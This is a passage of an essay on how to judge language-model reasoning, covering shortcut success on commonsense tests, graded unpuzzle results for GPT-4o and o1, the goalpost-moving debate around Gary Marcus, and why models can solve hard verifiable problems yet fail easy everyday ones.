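A model can also pass without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a commonsense test that asks what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get it "removed" or "repaired", and the solver must decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. People write far more often about repairing roofs than trees, so a model could choose correctly from word associations alone. To check, researchers altered the sentences until they made no sense. RoBERTa still chose the right answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

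For the unpuzzles, four people read the models' working as well as their answers. GPT-4o got 19 of the 97 right, but 13 of those solutions contained irrelevant or mistaken material from the original puzzle. o1 got 58 right, and six of those had the same problem. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 looked for the contradiction that settles the original, didn't find it, and concluded correctly, but without proof, that the answer must be yes. Counting only correct solutions free of such material, GPT-4o had six and o1 had 52, a much larger improvement than the scores suggest.

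A model doesn't have to solve the problem as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf call that demand "mechanistic chauvinism" and argue that the model's method needs to be general enough to work on new cases. The shifted and sealed items test this directly. Even a pass on all of them would show only that the model no longer fails altered puzzles. It would be a mistake to call the result "reasoning" and assume that it extends to physics or social life.

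### Whether critics move the goalposts

The cycle that Alexander described in *My Bet* is the basis of the standard complaint that critics move the goalposts. In the discussion of the 2025 LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, one reader reported having this argument with colleagues about once a week. The reader wrote that most of them accepted only the specific thing they had just seen and didn't extrapolate.

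A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* gave the best reply. To call a model generally intelligent is to claim that it has the flexibility of a human being, and nobody has a fixed list of what that flexibility consists of. Changing the test is therefore not unfair, as it would be if the model's maker were competing for a prize. As long as people keep finding significant human abilities that each new model lacks, they can reasonably say that it isn't generally intelligent yet, even if those abilities follow no pattern.

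The reply works for the claim that a particular model lacks general intelligence, because one important gap is enough to support that claim, even if an earlier one has closed. It doesn't work for the claim that the method can never do some particular thing. Someone who wrongly makes that claim should admit the error before moving to another example, and should probably be less confident about the next one. If five supposedly permanent limits in a row have been overcome, a sixth deserves some suspicion, even if nothing is wrong with the example itself.

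Marcus has made both kinds of claim. In 2022 he answered the complaint by saying that his goalposts hadn't moved since *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book he wrote with Davis, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. This fairly answers the charge that he invents new standards. But the standards are broad, such as causal and physical reasoning, and a critic can keep them while changing the examples indefinitely. In the test described above, the critic would write next to the pass criterion which claim they would give up if the model passed.

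The weak point in the commenter's reply is the word "significant", because each side can decide after the fact which gaps count as significant. A failure on altered riddles could be minor or a sign of something serious, depending on what else it predicts.

### Easy failures beside hard successes

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

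A person who fails an easy question probably can't answer a hard one on the same subject. Someone who can't add fractions, for example, won't prove theorems. Language models have never followed this rule closely. GPT-4o scored 75% on hard puzzles but only 20% on their trivial versions. Failing an easy question is therefore very weak evidence about the hardest problems a model can solve. In 2024, Taelin argued that GPTs would never produce new science because they failed a children's puzzle. That argument depended on this rule and was wrong.

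The inference fails in the other direction too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models can solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics and programming have an advantage that most tasks lack, which is that a computer can reject wrong answers. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of attempts. With 500 independent attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of at least one success is

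1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Now suppose a model answers everyday questions correctly 99% of the time, with nobody checking. The chance that it gets through 100 of them without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The first model still produces the proof despite being wrong 99 times out of 100, while the second is almost always right but will probably fail its user within the week. These numbers are invented, and a mathematician also guided the work on the Riemann proof, but the example shows why the same technology can produce both a spectacular result and an unreliable assistant.

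Failures on easy questions matter most when judging a model's reliability, and unreliability has always been Marcus's central complaint. Even then, how much they matter depends a lot on how often such questions come up in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 resembled a famous puzzle with a changed detail, and a model failed 70% of those, these failures would add only 0.07 percentage points to its overall error rate.

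The same habit could still do great harm if it affects serious work. A doctor might describe a textbook case in which one detail, such as an allergy, rules out the usual treatment. A model that recalls the textbook answer and overlooks the detail would be making the mistake that the altered puzzles measure. To test whether models that fail the puzzles also fail such cases, researchers could write the same three forms of each item with medical cases in place of riddles.
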